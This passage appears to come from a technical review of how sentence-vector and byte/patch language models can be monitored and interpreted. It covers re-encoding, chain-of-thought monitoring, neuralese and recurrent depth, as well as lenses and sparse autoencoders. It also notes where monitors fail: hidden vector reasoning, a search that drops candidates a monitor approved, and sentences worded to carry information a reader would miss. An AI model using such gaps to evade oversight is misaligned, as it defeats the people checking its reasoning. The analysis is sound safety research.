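| Token model | Number of the chosen token | No |
| Byte Latent Transformer | Written bytes, encoded as patches | No |
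| SentenceVAE | Encoding of the decoded clause | No |
| SONAR-LLM, published code | Encoding of the decoded sentence | Almost none |
| Large Concept Model | Predicted vector | Yes |

The entry for SONAR-LLM is qualified because its program keeps several candidate texts while it generates. With the default settings, it extends each of four candidates in four ways, ranks the 16 results by the decoder's probabilities and keeps the top four. It chooses the final text only at the end, and the running scores influence that choice. A monitor that follows only the leading candidate may approve sentences that the program later drops and miss the ones that replace them. The monitor has to check all four candidates or wait for the final text.

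Re-encoding has limits even without such a search. A model could word its sentences to carry information that a human reader would not notice, and the encoder would pass that wording on. The main network can also compute a lot between sentences. Re-encoding guarantees that the monitor has the text that later steps depend on, but the monitor may still misunderstand it.

### What re-encoding might cost

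An operator could add re-encoding to the Large Concept Model without changing its weights, because SONAR's encoder and decoder share one vector space. This would probably add little computation, since the encoder makes one pass over the sentence, while the diffusion process runs a much wider network 40 times.

The delay from re-encoding may be a bigger drawback, because the main network has to wait for the last word of each sentence before starting the next. Vector feedback lets the main network start the next sentence while the decoder is still writing the current one, or lets the program decode many sentences at once. Re-encoding also requires the operator to choose an output language before generation begins, and the operator can't later reuse the same vectors for another language.

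Re-encoding could make the output worse or better. The text may lack details that the vector held, as Qiu and colleagues found when they replaced video vectors with re-encoded captions. But the Large Concept Model learned from vectors of real sentences, and the vector of a re-encoded sentence resembles those more closely than a predicted vector does. Re-encoding could therefore stop small errors in the vectors from building up. Anyone with a suitable computer could test this on the two-tower model that Musacchio and colleagues trained, since *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B* gives instructions for downloading it and running it with Meta's code.

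SentenceVAE's speeds suggest that the extra computation need not be prohibitive. The original 125-million-parameter OPT model generated 215 tokens per second. The sentence-level version generated 653 with a one-layer encoder and decoder, and 332 with four layers in each. These measurements may not include the re-encoding step. SONAR's encoder and decoder have 24 layers each, so they would slow a model of this size far more.

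Hwang and Jeon (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, adapted a pretrained token model to predict sentence vectors and ran it in two modes. In the discretized mode, the program decodes each predicted vector into text and encodes that text again. In the continuous mode, it uses only the vectors. On tasks in mathematics, logic, common sense and planning, the continuous mode performed competitively with a model that wrote out its reasoning, and it used about half the arithmetic on average. This gives developers a financial reason to leave out the text. Hwang and Jeon also built SentenceLens, a tool that decodes the model's intermediate states into sentences. A monitor can read these sentences in the continuous mode, but they may leave out something important because the model does not continue from them.

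### A sentence-level model as the monitor

Sentence vectors might also help monitor ordinary token models. A small exploratory project tested whether a vector model that needs little compute can predict what a token model is about to write, so that an operator could stop a harmful answer before it appears. The researchers had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 19 paragraphs for each of a million prompts and encoded every paragraph as one SONAR vector. They trained versions of Meta's regression model to predict the vectors of the coming paragraphs.

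The best vector model, with 24 layers, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with the real paragraphs. A two-layer version, 48 times smaller, reached 0.53, so such a monitor could need very little compute. Given only the prompt, the small model scored 0.78 on the first paragraph, which was often just a title that the prompt had specified. For comparison, Llama answered the same prompts again with more randomness. It scored 0.91 on the first paragraph but generally did worse than the vector models on the others.

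It would be wrong to conclude that the vector models forecast Llama's answers better than Llama does. Regression predicts an average, and averages do well on this measure. Suppose that two continuations are equally likely and that their vectors, both of length 1, have a cosine similarity of 0.4. A model that commits to one of them scores 1 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, or 0.7 on average. The midpoint between the two vectors has a cosine similarity of

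√((1 + 0.4)/2) ≈ 0.84

with either one, although it may not correspond to any answer that Llama would write. If one continuation is harmless and the other dangerous, a monitor that lands halfway between them is of little use.

The experiment also did not test the monitor on harmful answers, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. SONAR works poorly on text of more than about 250 characters, and many paragraphs are longer than that. The scoring ignored paragraphs the model predicted beyond the end of the real answer and penalised correct ideas that appeared one paragraph early or late. Some forecasts were poor. The decoded text of one stated three times, in almost the same words, that climate change is altering how people live. The project is best regarded as a baseline for later methods, which was one of its stated aims.

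### Readable chains of thought

The distinction between vector feedback and re-encoding also underlies a much larger debate about models that reason before they answer. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them as input for later steps. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it must produce the next token, so for a hard problem it has to write down a partial result and continue from there. A monitor can read these steps, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that doing so had helped it catch misaligned behaviour in a model it was training.

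In a position paper that year, Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. A chain of thought is useful because long reasoning has to pass through it, even though it is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model. That could change if developers trained models to do more of their reasoning in internal vectors. Researchers call such reasoning neuralese.

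*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* makes the idea measurable by counting serial operations, large calculations that each need the result of the one before. It adapts a definition by the researcher Fabien Roger and allows at most 10,000 of these operations (Roger allowed 100,000) before information has to pass through a format people can understand, such as tokens. The post counts five operations per transformer layer, so Qwen3-235B, a very deep open model from 2025 with 94 layers, performs 470 for each token.

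The Large Concept Model can be measured in the same way. For each sentence, its 7-billion-parameter version uses 5 layers to process the context and 14 layers in each of 40 denoising steps:

5 + 40 × 14 = 565 layers, or about 2,800 operations

This is a low estimate, because the denoising layers contain an extra attention step. With vector feedback, each sentence continues from the vectors before it, so the chain passes 10,000 operations by the fourth sentence at the latest and keeps growing. With re-encoding, the chain starts again after every sentence. A monitor that decodes the vectors does not shorten the chain, because the model never uses the decoded text.

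### Recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique called recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token:

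hᵣ₊₁ = B(hᵣ)

where B is the repeated block of layers and hᵣ is the internal state after r rounds. A block of 20 layers that runs four times has the depth of 80 layers but needs to store the weights of only 20. According to Hashim, the commercial attraction is better performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

Recurrent depth can be added to a model without changing its token list. Each token still selects a row of the embedding table, and a reader can still recover the input and output exactly from a log of token numbers. But the more a model can work out between two tokens, the less of its reasoning has to appear in its output. Fixed tokens therefore do not guarantee readable reasoning, and a patch model with the same depth between outputs is not necessarily harder to monitor.

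The report alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main concern, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), was that developers would scale the technique up until a model reasons almost entirely in internal vectors. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

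OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He replied that its computational depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of OpenAI's research. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. If GPT-4 was about as deep as Qwen3-235B, Astra would perform fewer than 1,000 serial operations per token, far below the post's limit of 10,000. The Large Concept Model already far exceeds Astra by that measure, but it is a weak research model, and hidden reasoning is more dangerous in a highly capable one.

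Pachocki's figure is for one model, and the next model may not stay within it. Hashim reports that some critics object to any step that weakens monitoring, however small, because the norm against such steps is easier to defend while no company has broken it.

There are also reasons to doubt that developers will go much further. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which predates the reports on Astra, notes that customers and developers value readable reasoning because it helps them find faults. Deeper models take longer to process each piece of training data, which limits how much they can learn in a training run of a given length. If processing each token requires the previous token's final internal state, developers can no longer train a model on all the tokens of a text in parallel.

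This last obstacle does not apply to recurrent depth as described above, because the rounds for one token do not depend on the finished rounds of the previous one. Sentence-vector models avoid it too, because during training they receive the vectors of real sentences and can process a whole document in parallel. Meta also created a large collection of continuous training data for such models by encoding billions of sentences with SONAR, which weakens the post's argument that developers have none.

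A few people expect vectors to make monitoring easier. They argue that heavy training will eventually make written chains of thought unreadable anyway, and that a vector holding one complete thought might be easier to interpret than a string of tokens whose meanings have drifted. One proponent put the chance that this view is wrong at about 80%.

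## Interpreting byte and patch representations

A patch model's output is as easy to read as a token model's. Explaining why the model wrote it is harder, because that requires working out what the vectors inside the network represent. For token models, researchers have tools that use little computation to turn such a vector into a short list of words. These tools take the words from the token list, which the main network of a patch model doesn't have.

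### Lenses that take their words from the token list

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. For a vector h from an earlier layer and the unembedding W, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm rescales the vector as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of every token on the list. The method assumes that middle layers represent things in the same way as the last layer, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

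In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented a method that corrects for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give the details. They measure how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, and they average the result over 1,000 prompts:

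J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Each row of W · J is an activity pattern for one token. The more strongly a vector contains that pattern, the more it tends to make the model write the token, now or later.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of each vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The patterns are therefore part of the model's reasoning, at least on these prompts.

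Without a J-lens, researchers would lose a useful view of a patch model's reasoning, but that view is incomplete even in token models. In those models, the part of a vector that a small set of the lens's patterns can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

### Reading a patch through the decoder

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, divides the J-lens into three steps: the Jacobian (the matrix J), the final normalisation and the unembedding. Only the unembedding needs a token list. A researcher could compute J for the main network of the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) in the usual way but, without a token list, would have no words to attach to the result.

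BLT has an output matrix at the end of its decoder, with 256 rows, one per byte value. Using it as the last step of a lens would give single letters. The J-lens would also lose their order because it averages over all later positions. A vector that represents "spider" might at best score highly for the letters s, p, i, d, e and r, which also spell "prides".

The decoder itself could turn a patch vector into a longer piece of text, but it never works from the patch vector alone. In the equations that Pagnoni and colleagues give, each byte's state helps to determine what the decoder takes from the patch. Simplified to one attention head, the step is

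b = d + Wₒ · Σₘ aₘ · vₘ

Here d is the byte's state and Wₒ is a learned matrix. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder splits the main network's output for a patch into four smaller pieces, and vₘ is the value of piece m. The weights aₘ come from queries and keys as in the encoder, except that the query now comes from the byte. The byte's state therefore affects the result both directly and through the weights aₘ. The decoder repeats this step in each of its layers, and a transformer layer between these steps mixes in information from earlier bytes.

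In the *Game of Thrones* example, the decoder generates "eorge R.R. Martin" with the help of the main network's output for the patch "G". If the decoder gets the whole name right, a researcher cannot conclude that the main network's output contained it. Even the small entropy model can predict the rest fairly well after "Ge", and the decoder is slightly larger, so it could probably complete much of the name from the bytes alone.

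To separate the two contributions, a researcher could keep the byte states, replace the main network's output with one from an unrelated text, and check whether the decoder still writes "eorge R.R. Martin". If it does, the byte states were enough to produce it. In H-Net, the decoder may receive a blend of outputs from several patches, so the experiment would have to replace all of those outputs.

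A different way to label patch vectors is to avoid output matrices altogether. Gurnee and colleagues developed such a method for their own models because the J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. On a transcript about blackmail, for example, it returned "black". For their template lens, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, and recorded the model's vectors at the end of each passage. The pattern for word w is

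t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average vector for passages leading up to w, μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how the vectors vary, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With about 12,700 words, this lens returned "blackmail" in full. Swapping the patterns for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

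The formula doesn't require tokens, so it should also be possible to compute these patterns from BLT's patch vectors. But each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens can only find words on its list. It is also less reliable than the J-lens in some respects. When the model's next word was on the list, the final-layer reading included it in the top ten only 67% of the time.

Models converted from token models might be easier to interpret. Bolmo's main network was initialized from Olmo 3's, so applying Olmo 3's unembedding to it may still give readable results. A logit lens should work unchanged on Bao and colleagues' intermediate model, which still outputs tokens.

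### How many strings share a row

The inputs to a BLT model are also harder to label than token embeddings. The encoder adds hashed n-gram embeddings to each byte's vector, and different strings can share a row in these tables. For strings of three bytes, there are

256³ = 16,777,216 possible strings

and a table with 500,000 rows has to hold about 34 of them per row. Such a row has no single meaning that a researcher could look up. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), which studies similar tables in token models, describes the shared vector as a superposition of several meanings and finds that this makes learning less efficient.

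Most of these strings never occur in text, so the practical overlap is much smaller.

| Three-byte strings | Number | Average per row |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of bytes | 16,777,216 | 34 |
| Possible in valid UTF-8 | about 6.4 million | 13 |
| Made of the 95 printable ASCII characters | 857,375 | 1.7 |
| Made of lower-case English letters and spaces | 19,683 | 0.04 |

If the hash function assigns strings to rows as evenly as random draws would, about 96% of the strings in the last group don't share a row with any other string in that group. When a common string such as "ing" does share a row with a very rare one, nearly all the training updates to that row come from "ing". Anyone with the hash formula and a large sample of text can list the strings for each row and count how often each occurs, so they could label many rows of the three-byte table fairly accurately.

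This would not work for the longest strings. The largest entropy-patched model trained on about 4.5 trillion bytes, which could contain up to 9 million different eight-byte strings for each row. Even if only one in a thousand were distinct, 9,000 strings would share each row. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) also points out that training may never cover all possible combinations when the strings are long. In BLT, a new eight-byte string still gets a row, but the row's vector reflects whatever other strings the hash function assigned to that row.

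The encoder can still distinguish many of these strings, because it adds the byte's own vector to rows from six tables. Two strings that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others. Collisions are therefore a bigger problem for a researcher inspecting a single row than for the model.

By BLT's published formula, strings that differ in a single byte never share a row of a 500,000-row hash table. Their hash values before the final division differ by the difference between the two bytes (at most 255) times a power of a large prime, which cannot be a multiple of 500,000. "cat" and "car", for example, are two rows apart. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that collisions may help a model by making similar strings share a vector. A shared row might then stand for a family of related strings, but in BLT those strings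 would have to differ in at least two bytes, and the hash function ignores their meaning.

Developers can avoid much of the problem. In an earlier version of BLT, Pagnoni and colleagues gave the most frequent strings of each length their own rows and hashed only the rest. They compared this with hashing alone in 1-billion-parameter models with the same total number of rows. Both versions reached 0.830 bits per byte on the training data, and the version with dedicated rows was only slightly worse on Wikipedia, at 0.844 against 0.840. Half of the rows in that version could have had exact labels, because each represented a single string. The BLT models in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) don't use hash tables.

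### Word-like structure without patches

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study so far of the inside of byte models. The researchers trained byte models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters and compared them with token models with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The byte models are flat, so every layer keeps one vector per byte and no component groups bytes into patches. The researchers wanted to know whether such a model develops word-like units by itself.

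The first experiment measured the 1-billion-parameter model's attention as it copied strings of several English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and several consecutive output bytes attended to the same position. The model thus seems to collect information about a word at its end, much as token models combine the pieces of a split word at its last token.

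Wang and colleagues tested whether the information at those positions is sufficient, which an attention pattern does not prove. They divided the text into spans of about four bytes with a method like BLT's, averaged the vectors in each span, and ran layers 21 to 27 of the 28-layer model on only the averages. Without retraining, the model performed nearly as well as before, but it did much worse when the compressed section began before about layer 17. The same treatment damaged the token model wherever they applied it.

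The contrast between the byte and token models is weaker evidence than it looks. Merging four tokens combines several words, whereas merging four bytes combines a word or less. The byte model also received averages of four neighbouring bytes during the first 30% of training, and the token model had no similar training. Both this training and the hashed embeddings that the byte model shares with BLT may have encouraged it to form local groups.

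Wang and colleagues also measured how the difficulty of prediction varies along a text, this time including BLT and H-Net. The table gives the shares of bytes that were very easy and very hard to predict. For token models, the loss on each token counts equally towards all its bytes.

| Model | At most 0.001 bits per byte | More than 4 bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model, 1B | 23.3% | 7.43% |
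| BLT-1B | 25.7% | 6.62% |
| H-Net, one stage | 22.5% | 7.53% |
| Token model, 1B | 1.5% | 2.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 1.18% |

The three byte-level designs have nearly identical loss distributions, although only two of them use patches. The bytes that are hard to predict lie mostly near the boundaries of word-like units, and the easy ones complete a unit that has already begun. When the researchers averaged the flat model's losses over the spans of a tokenizer's tokens, the distribution closely matched the token model's. The difference between the byte-level models and the token model therefore comes mainly from how finely they divide the text. With the finer division, a researcher can see which letter of a name was hard for the model to predict, which a token's single probability doesn't show.

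The study does not test what an individual vector means, and it examines the internals of only the flat models. It found evidence that word-like units form near word endings, so BLT's patch vectors plausibly represent something similar, but nobody has checked this directly.

### Probes, features and moving boundaries

There is very little other work of this kind. No published study seems to have applied a lens, a probe or a sparse autoencoder to the internal states of BLT or H-Net. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that runs to well over 100 pages, has sections on the logit lens, the J-lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, but none on byte or patch models.

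The gap probably reflects a lack of interest more than a technical barrier, because probes and sparse autoencoders depend less on the token list than lenses do. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen property, such as whether a text is about medicine, from the network's vectors. It needs labelled examples, which can be patches as well as tokens. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many. Researchers often label a feature by collecting the passages where it is most active, which would also work with patches. They could not use the other common method, listing the tokens that a feature makes more likely.

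Patches make labels less precise. A feature that is active on "eorge R.R. Martin" could be responding to the first name, the surname, the initials or the person. A probe for parts of speech would need a rule for patches that cover two words or half a word.

Attribution is harder to transfer. It estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, for example by replacing a word and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls. In BLT, the replacement can also change the entropy of later bytes and so move patch boundaries. The measured effect then combines the word's influence with that of the new boundaries.

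Let f be the probability of the answer, x the original text, x′ the edited text and B(x) the boundaries that the model would normally choose for x. If both texts have the same number of bytes, the total effect is

f(x, B(x)) − f(x′, B(x′)) = [f(x, B(x)) − f(x′, B(x))] + [f(x′, B(x)) − f(x′, B(x′))]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the word with the boundaries held fixed, and the second is the effect of moving the boundaries. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 for the original text, 0.5 for the edited text with the old boundaries, and 0.3 for the edited text with its own boundaries. The total drop is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the word and 0.2 from the boundaries. The boundary effect can be large in practice. In Vera Zúñiga's tests on school maths problems, moving boundaries without changing the text more than doubled accuracy.

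A researcher can easily hold the boundaries fixed in BLT by overriding the separate network that places them. H-Net's router places boundaries based on the model's own hidden states, as Dang and colleagues describe, so an early edit to the text can affect both the router's input and where it places later boundaries. A researcher would have to fix the boundaries at every stage, along with the scores that H-Net uses to blend patch outputs. The old boundaries may also fit the edited text poorly, which would introduce another error.

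Gradient methods measure the effect of tiny changes to the input vectors. These changes don't move BLT's patch boundaries, so the methods capture only the word's own effect and would miss a case where a word matters mainly because it starts a new patch.

Replacing a word in the input can cause alignment problems in both token models and BLT, but they are milder in token models. In a token model, if the replacement has a different number of tokens, later positions no longer line up between the two runs. Researchers usually choose words with the same number of tokens, which they can check in advance against the token vocabulary. With BLT, they would have to run the entropy model on both texts first to find the patch boundaries.

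### One position for a word or a name

Token models often spread a name over several positions, so a researcher has to find out where the network combines the pieces. Patches could make this easier. In BLT, the vector for the patch "eorge R.R. Martin" is an obvious place to look for what the model represents about the author, and a probe would need to examine only one position instead of four or five.

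This advantage depends on where the patch boundaries fall, and BLT can split the same name differently in different texts. Starting a patch at every space would give most English words one position each, wherever they occur. The BLT model that did this scored about three points lower on Meta's tests than the one with the best entropy rule. Developers who value interpretability might accept that loss. Names of several words would still span several patches, and Chinese would need a different rule.

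Byte models have a clearer advantage in spelling. A token model receives a common word as a single number, so it has to learn the letters indirectly, and a researcher cannot point to the part of the input that represents each one. In a byte model, every letter of an English word has its own vector. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word editing, Wang and colleagues' byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 99.9%, against 80.8% for the matching token model. Their smallest byte model scored 99.2%, far above the 54.1% that Pagnoni and colleagues reported for a much larger BLT, so the two teams must have run the test differently.

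If a byte model miscounts the letters in a word, a researcher can change one letter at a time and trace the effect through the network. In BLT, this works directly in the encoder and decoder, but the main network receives only the combined patch vector. How much of the spelling survives in that vector is an open question. Researchers could test this with a simple probe, since Meta has released the weights of BLT-1B.

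## Interpreting sentence vectors

Patch vectors have no ready translation into words, but anyone can turn a SONAR vector into text with Meta's public decoder. A commenter on *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* asked whether any method could extract meaning from such a vector much more efficiently than decoding it. The author replied that every idea so far had been a variation on training a classifier.

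Decoding a sentence vector into text does not show which part of the vector stands for which part of the sentence, or what the main network uses from the vector when it predicts the next vector. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a vector is decodable (someone can get text out of it), that its features are nameable (a person can say what each one responds to), and that the model uses a feature (changing the feature would change what the model does).

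### A dictionary for SONAR

Pochinkov and Darmawan, in *SONAR SAEs*, published sparse autoencoders that they had trained on SONAR vectors. The subtitle of the accompanying paper calls the work a sandbox for interpreting neuralese, since SONAR gives researchers a manageable place to practise on vectors that carry whole thoughts. The largest model computes

f = TopK(Wₑ · (x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d · f + b

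Here x is a SONAR vector of 1,024 numbers, f is a list of 131,072 feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Wₑ, W_d, b and bₑ are learned. TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, one for each active feature. This version keeps 64 features per vector on average, so a complicated sentence can have more and a simple one fewer.

In a smaller comparison, Pochinkov and Darmawan trained four designs with 16,384 features each on about 10 million vectors. The large model used one of these designs and was trained on about 1.2 billion examples, which took about 32 hours on a single GPU.

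A sentence of 10 to 20 tokens has three to six active features per token, so the list of feature labels is longer than the sentence. The list is a poor substitute for reading the decoded text, but it is useful for comparing vectors, searching a large log for a topic, or choosing a direction to change in an experiment.

A feature list is also incomplete, because x̂ never equals x exactly. The usual measure of the loss is the fraction of variance unexplained:

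FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average vector. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a figure for e5, another encoder with 1,024 numbers per sentence. With 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, the unexplained fraction was below 0.08.

If a SONAR reconstruction had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.08, its error would be slightly smaller than the mildest noise in Meta's fragility test, which changed the vectors by about 10% of their variance. Most sentences would probably keep their gist. The error would be about 0.28 times as long as the vector. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* reports informal tests in which SONAR's text began to break down only when the added noise was about half as long as the vector.

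But a sparse autoencoder does best on patterns that recur in its training data, so it is most likely to lose rare details. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so a dictionary of 131,072 features cannot give each number its own. The autoencoder would have to combine features such as "7 in third place", which is possible only if SONAR represents digits and positions separately.

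Features in the e5 study also occur very unevenly. On average, each feature is active in about one sentence in 400, but the median feature is active in only about one in 100,000. In a collection of 3.8 million sentences, half of the features would each be active fewer than about 40 times. The paper treats this as a sign that the features capture specific, rare contexts. This skew also means that a few common features account for most activations, and that many labels would be based on very few examples.

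### What a label proves

Pochinkov and Darmawan labelled the SONAR features by having GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, describe what the ten sentences that most strongly activated each feature had in common. They then had the same model classify 12 sentences, four that strongly activated the feature and eight random ones, by whether they matched the description. For one feature, the model wrote "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat" and classified all 12 sentences correctly.

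This test catches labels that are much too broad. If the label were "English sentences", the model would accept all 12, and the F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, would be 0.5 instead of 1. It is much worse at catching labels that are slightly wrong. Suppose the cat feature really responded to any animal, and one random sentence in 50 mentioned an animal. The chance that none of the eight random sentences did would be

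0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

so "cat" and "animal" would usually score the same, as long as the four strong examples were about cats. Near misses, such as sentences about dogs, would make a harder test.

Pochinkov and Darmawan caution that a high score shows only self-consistency, because the same model writes and checks the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes another problem, which a separate checker would not fix. A label can predict when a feature is active but name only something correlated with what the feature does, and such a label may fail on different data.

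Even an accurate label may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In an automatic labelling test, the resulting features scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

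A sparse autoencoder could find a cat feature in SONAR's sentence vectors even if SONAR's weights were random. SONAR averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens, so the token for "cat" would still tend to push the average in a consistent direction. A feature that is also active for "gato" and "Katze" would be better evidence of a learned meaning, because the three words share no token. This is easy to check because SONAR covers 200 languages.

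### Moving words around inside a vector

Participants in an AI safety training programme ran small experiments to test how separately SONAR encodes words and their positions. They encoded a row of identical filler symbols with "dog" in one place, then moved the word along the row. The vectors traced an arc over about 20 positions. The difference between the vectors for two neighbouring positions also worked for another word. Adding it to the vector for a row with "cat" in second place produced text with "cat" in third place. With a different filler symbol, the arc changed completely and the difference vector no longer worked. SONAR therefore represents position, but in a direction that depends on the surrounding text.

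Word identity was easier to isolate. A difference vector between "cat" and "dog" turned "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". When the participants calculated the difference from examples with "dog" as the first word and either "dog" or "cat" as the fourth, the resulting vector replaced only the fourth word, turning "dog is happy dog now" into "dog is happy cat now".

The decoder limited what such edits could do. When the participants tried to replace the verb "bit" with "apple", the output contained the verb "likes" instead. A failed edit may therefore mean that the direction is wrong, or that the decoder replaced an odd result with a more ordinary one.

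An earlier project edited text through sparse-autoencoder features, using the T5 Bottleneck autoencoder. One of its features stood for nautical terms. Strengthening it turned a passage about software for creative work into one about ships, but also changed much of the remaining wording. A more careful method searched for a vector x′ that minimised

‖encode(x′) − f*‖²

where encode gives the feature strengths and f* is the original list with only the nautical feature changed. The result kept more of the original sentence structure. It still turned the "dreamers" of the original into "swimmers" and added a crew.

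The project's author chose these examples by hand, so they show that feature edits can work but not how often they do. Labeling a feature well also does not guarantee that editing it will have the intended effect. In a comparison of sparse autoencoders for token models, interpretability and usefulness for steering had a rank correlation of only about 0.3.

### Decoding the next paragraph

SONAR's decoder can also help interpret models that do not use sentence vectors. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B contains information about a paragraph it has not written yet. They had Llama write many texts and recorded its state at the blank line before each paragraph.

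Their SONAR method uses a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector, and SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text. The map's input is what the attention and feed-forward steps of Llama's last 12 layers add to the state. With 24 inputs of 3,072 numbers each and 1,024 outputs, the map has about 75 million weights. The researchers trained it on 100,000 examples.

A second method, the continuation method, gives Llama a prompt containing only a blank line, replaces the state at that line with the recorded state, and lets the model write. Anything specific in the resulting text must come from the recorded state. This method needs no training and does not use SONAR.

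For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues had Llama write from the empty prompt alone, or with the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph added. As an upper benchmark, they had Llama write a new paragraph with the whole preceding text available. To measure the loss from SONAR itself, they encoded and decoded the real paragraph.

The table compares each result with the paragraph that Llama originally wrote. Similarity is the cosine similarity computed with a separate text encoder. The other columns give the share of paragraphs that GPT-4o-mini judged to have a related subject, some shared detail, or shared detail with supporting facts.

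| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject | Some detail | Supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First ten tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Continuation method | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| SONAR method | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
| Real paragraph through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

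Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the information they decoded is equivalent to at least five tokens of future text. By this they mean that the decoded paragraph resembles the real one about as closely as a paragraph that Llama writes after seeing only the real paragraph's first five tokens, not that the state contains those tokens.

That equivalence in tokens varies with the paragraph. In the study's examples, one paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers", which reveals the topic, while another begins "In conclusion, the concept of", which reveals almost nothing. The equivalence also differs between subject and detail. The SONAR method identified the subject more often than ten real tokens did, but it recovered supporting facts much less often than five tokens did.

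When Llama wrote about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the SONAR method produced a fluent paragraph about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The continuation method produced a template with blanks for the year, the place and even the field. The template is arguably better for monitoring because its blanks show which details are missing, while a reader of the SONAR paragraph would have no reason to doubt the incorrect year and city.

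SONAR's encoding and decoding explain little of this loss, because real paragraphs that were encoded and then decoded had a similarity of 0.94 to the originals. Either Llama's state lacked the details at that point or the linear map could not extract them.

The same method did worse at decoding outlines of whole texts from the state just after the prompt. Only 54% of the outlines matched the subject at least moderately, and only 24% shared even minimal detail. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, came out as one about "small-scale dinosaurs". SONAR may account for some of the failure, since it becomes unreliable beyond about 250 characters and outlines can easily be longer.

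### Plans or topics

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text. By that definition the results are evidence of planning, but Llama's state could also hold a record of the topic so far. Paragraphs in one text usually share a subject, so a map that recovered only the current subject would often be right about the next paragraph. The limited-context baselines don't rule this out because they don't include the preceding text. A useful additional control would predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from those of the earlier paragraphs alone. If adding Llama's state improved that prediction, the state would hold information that an outside observer could not get as easily from the text.

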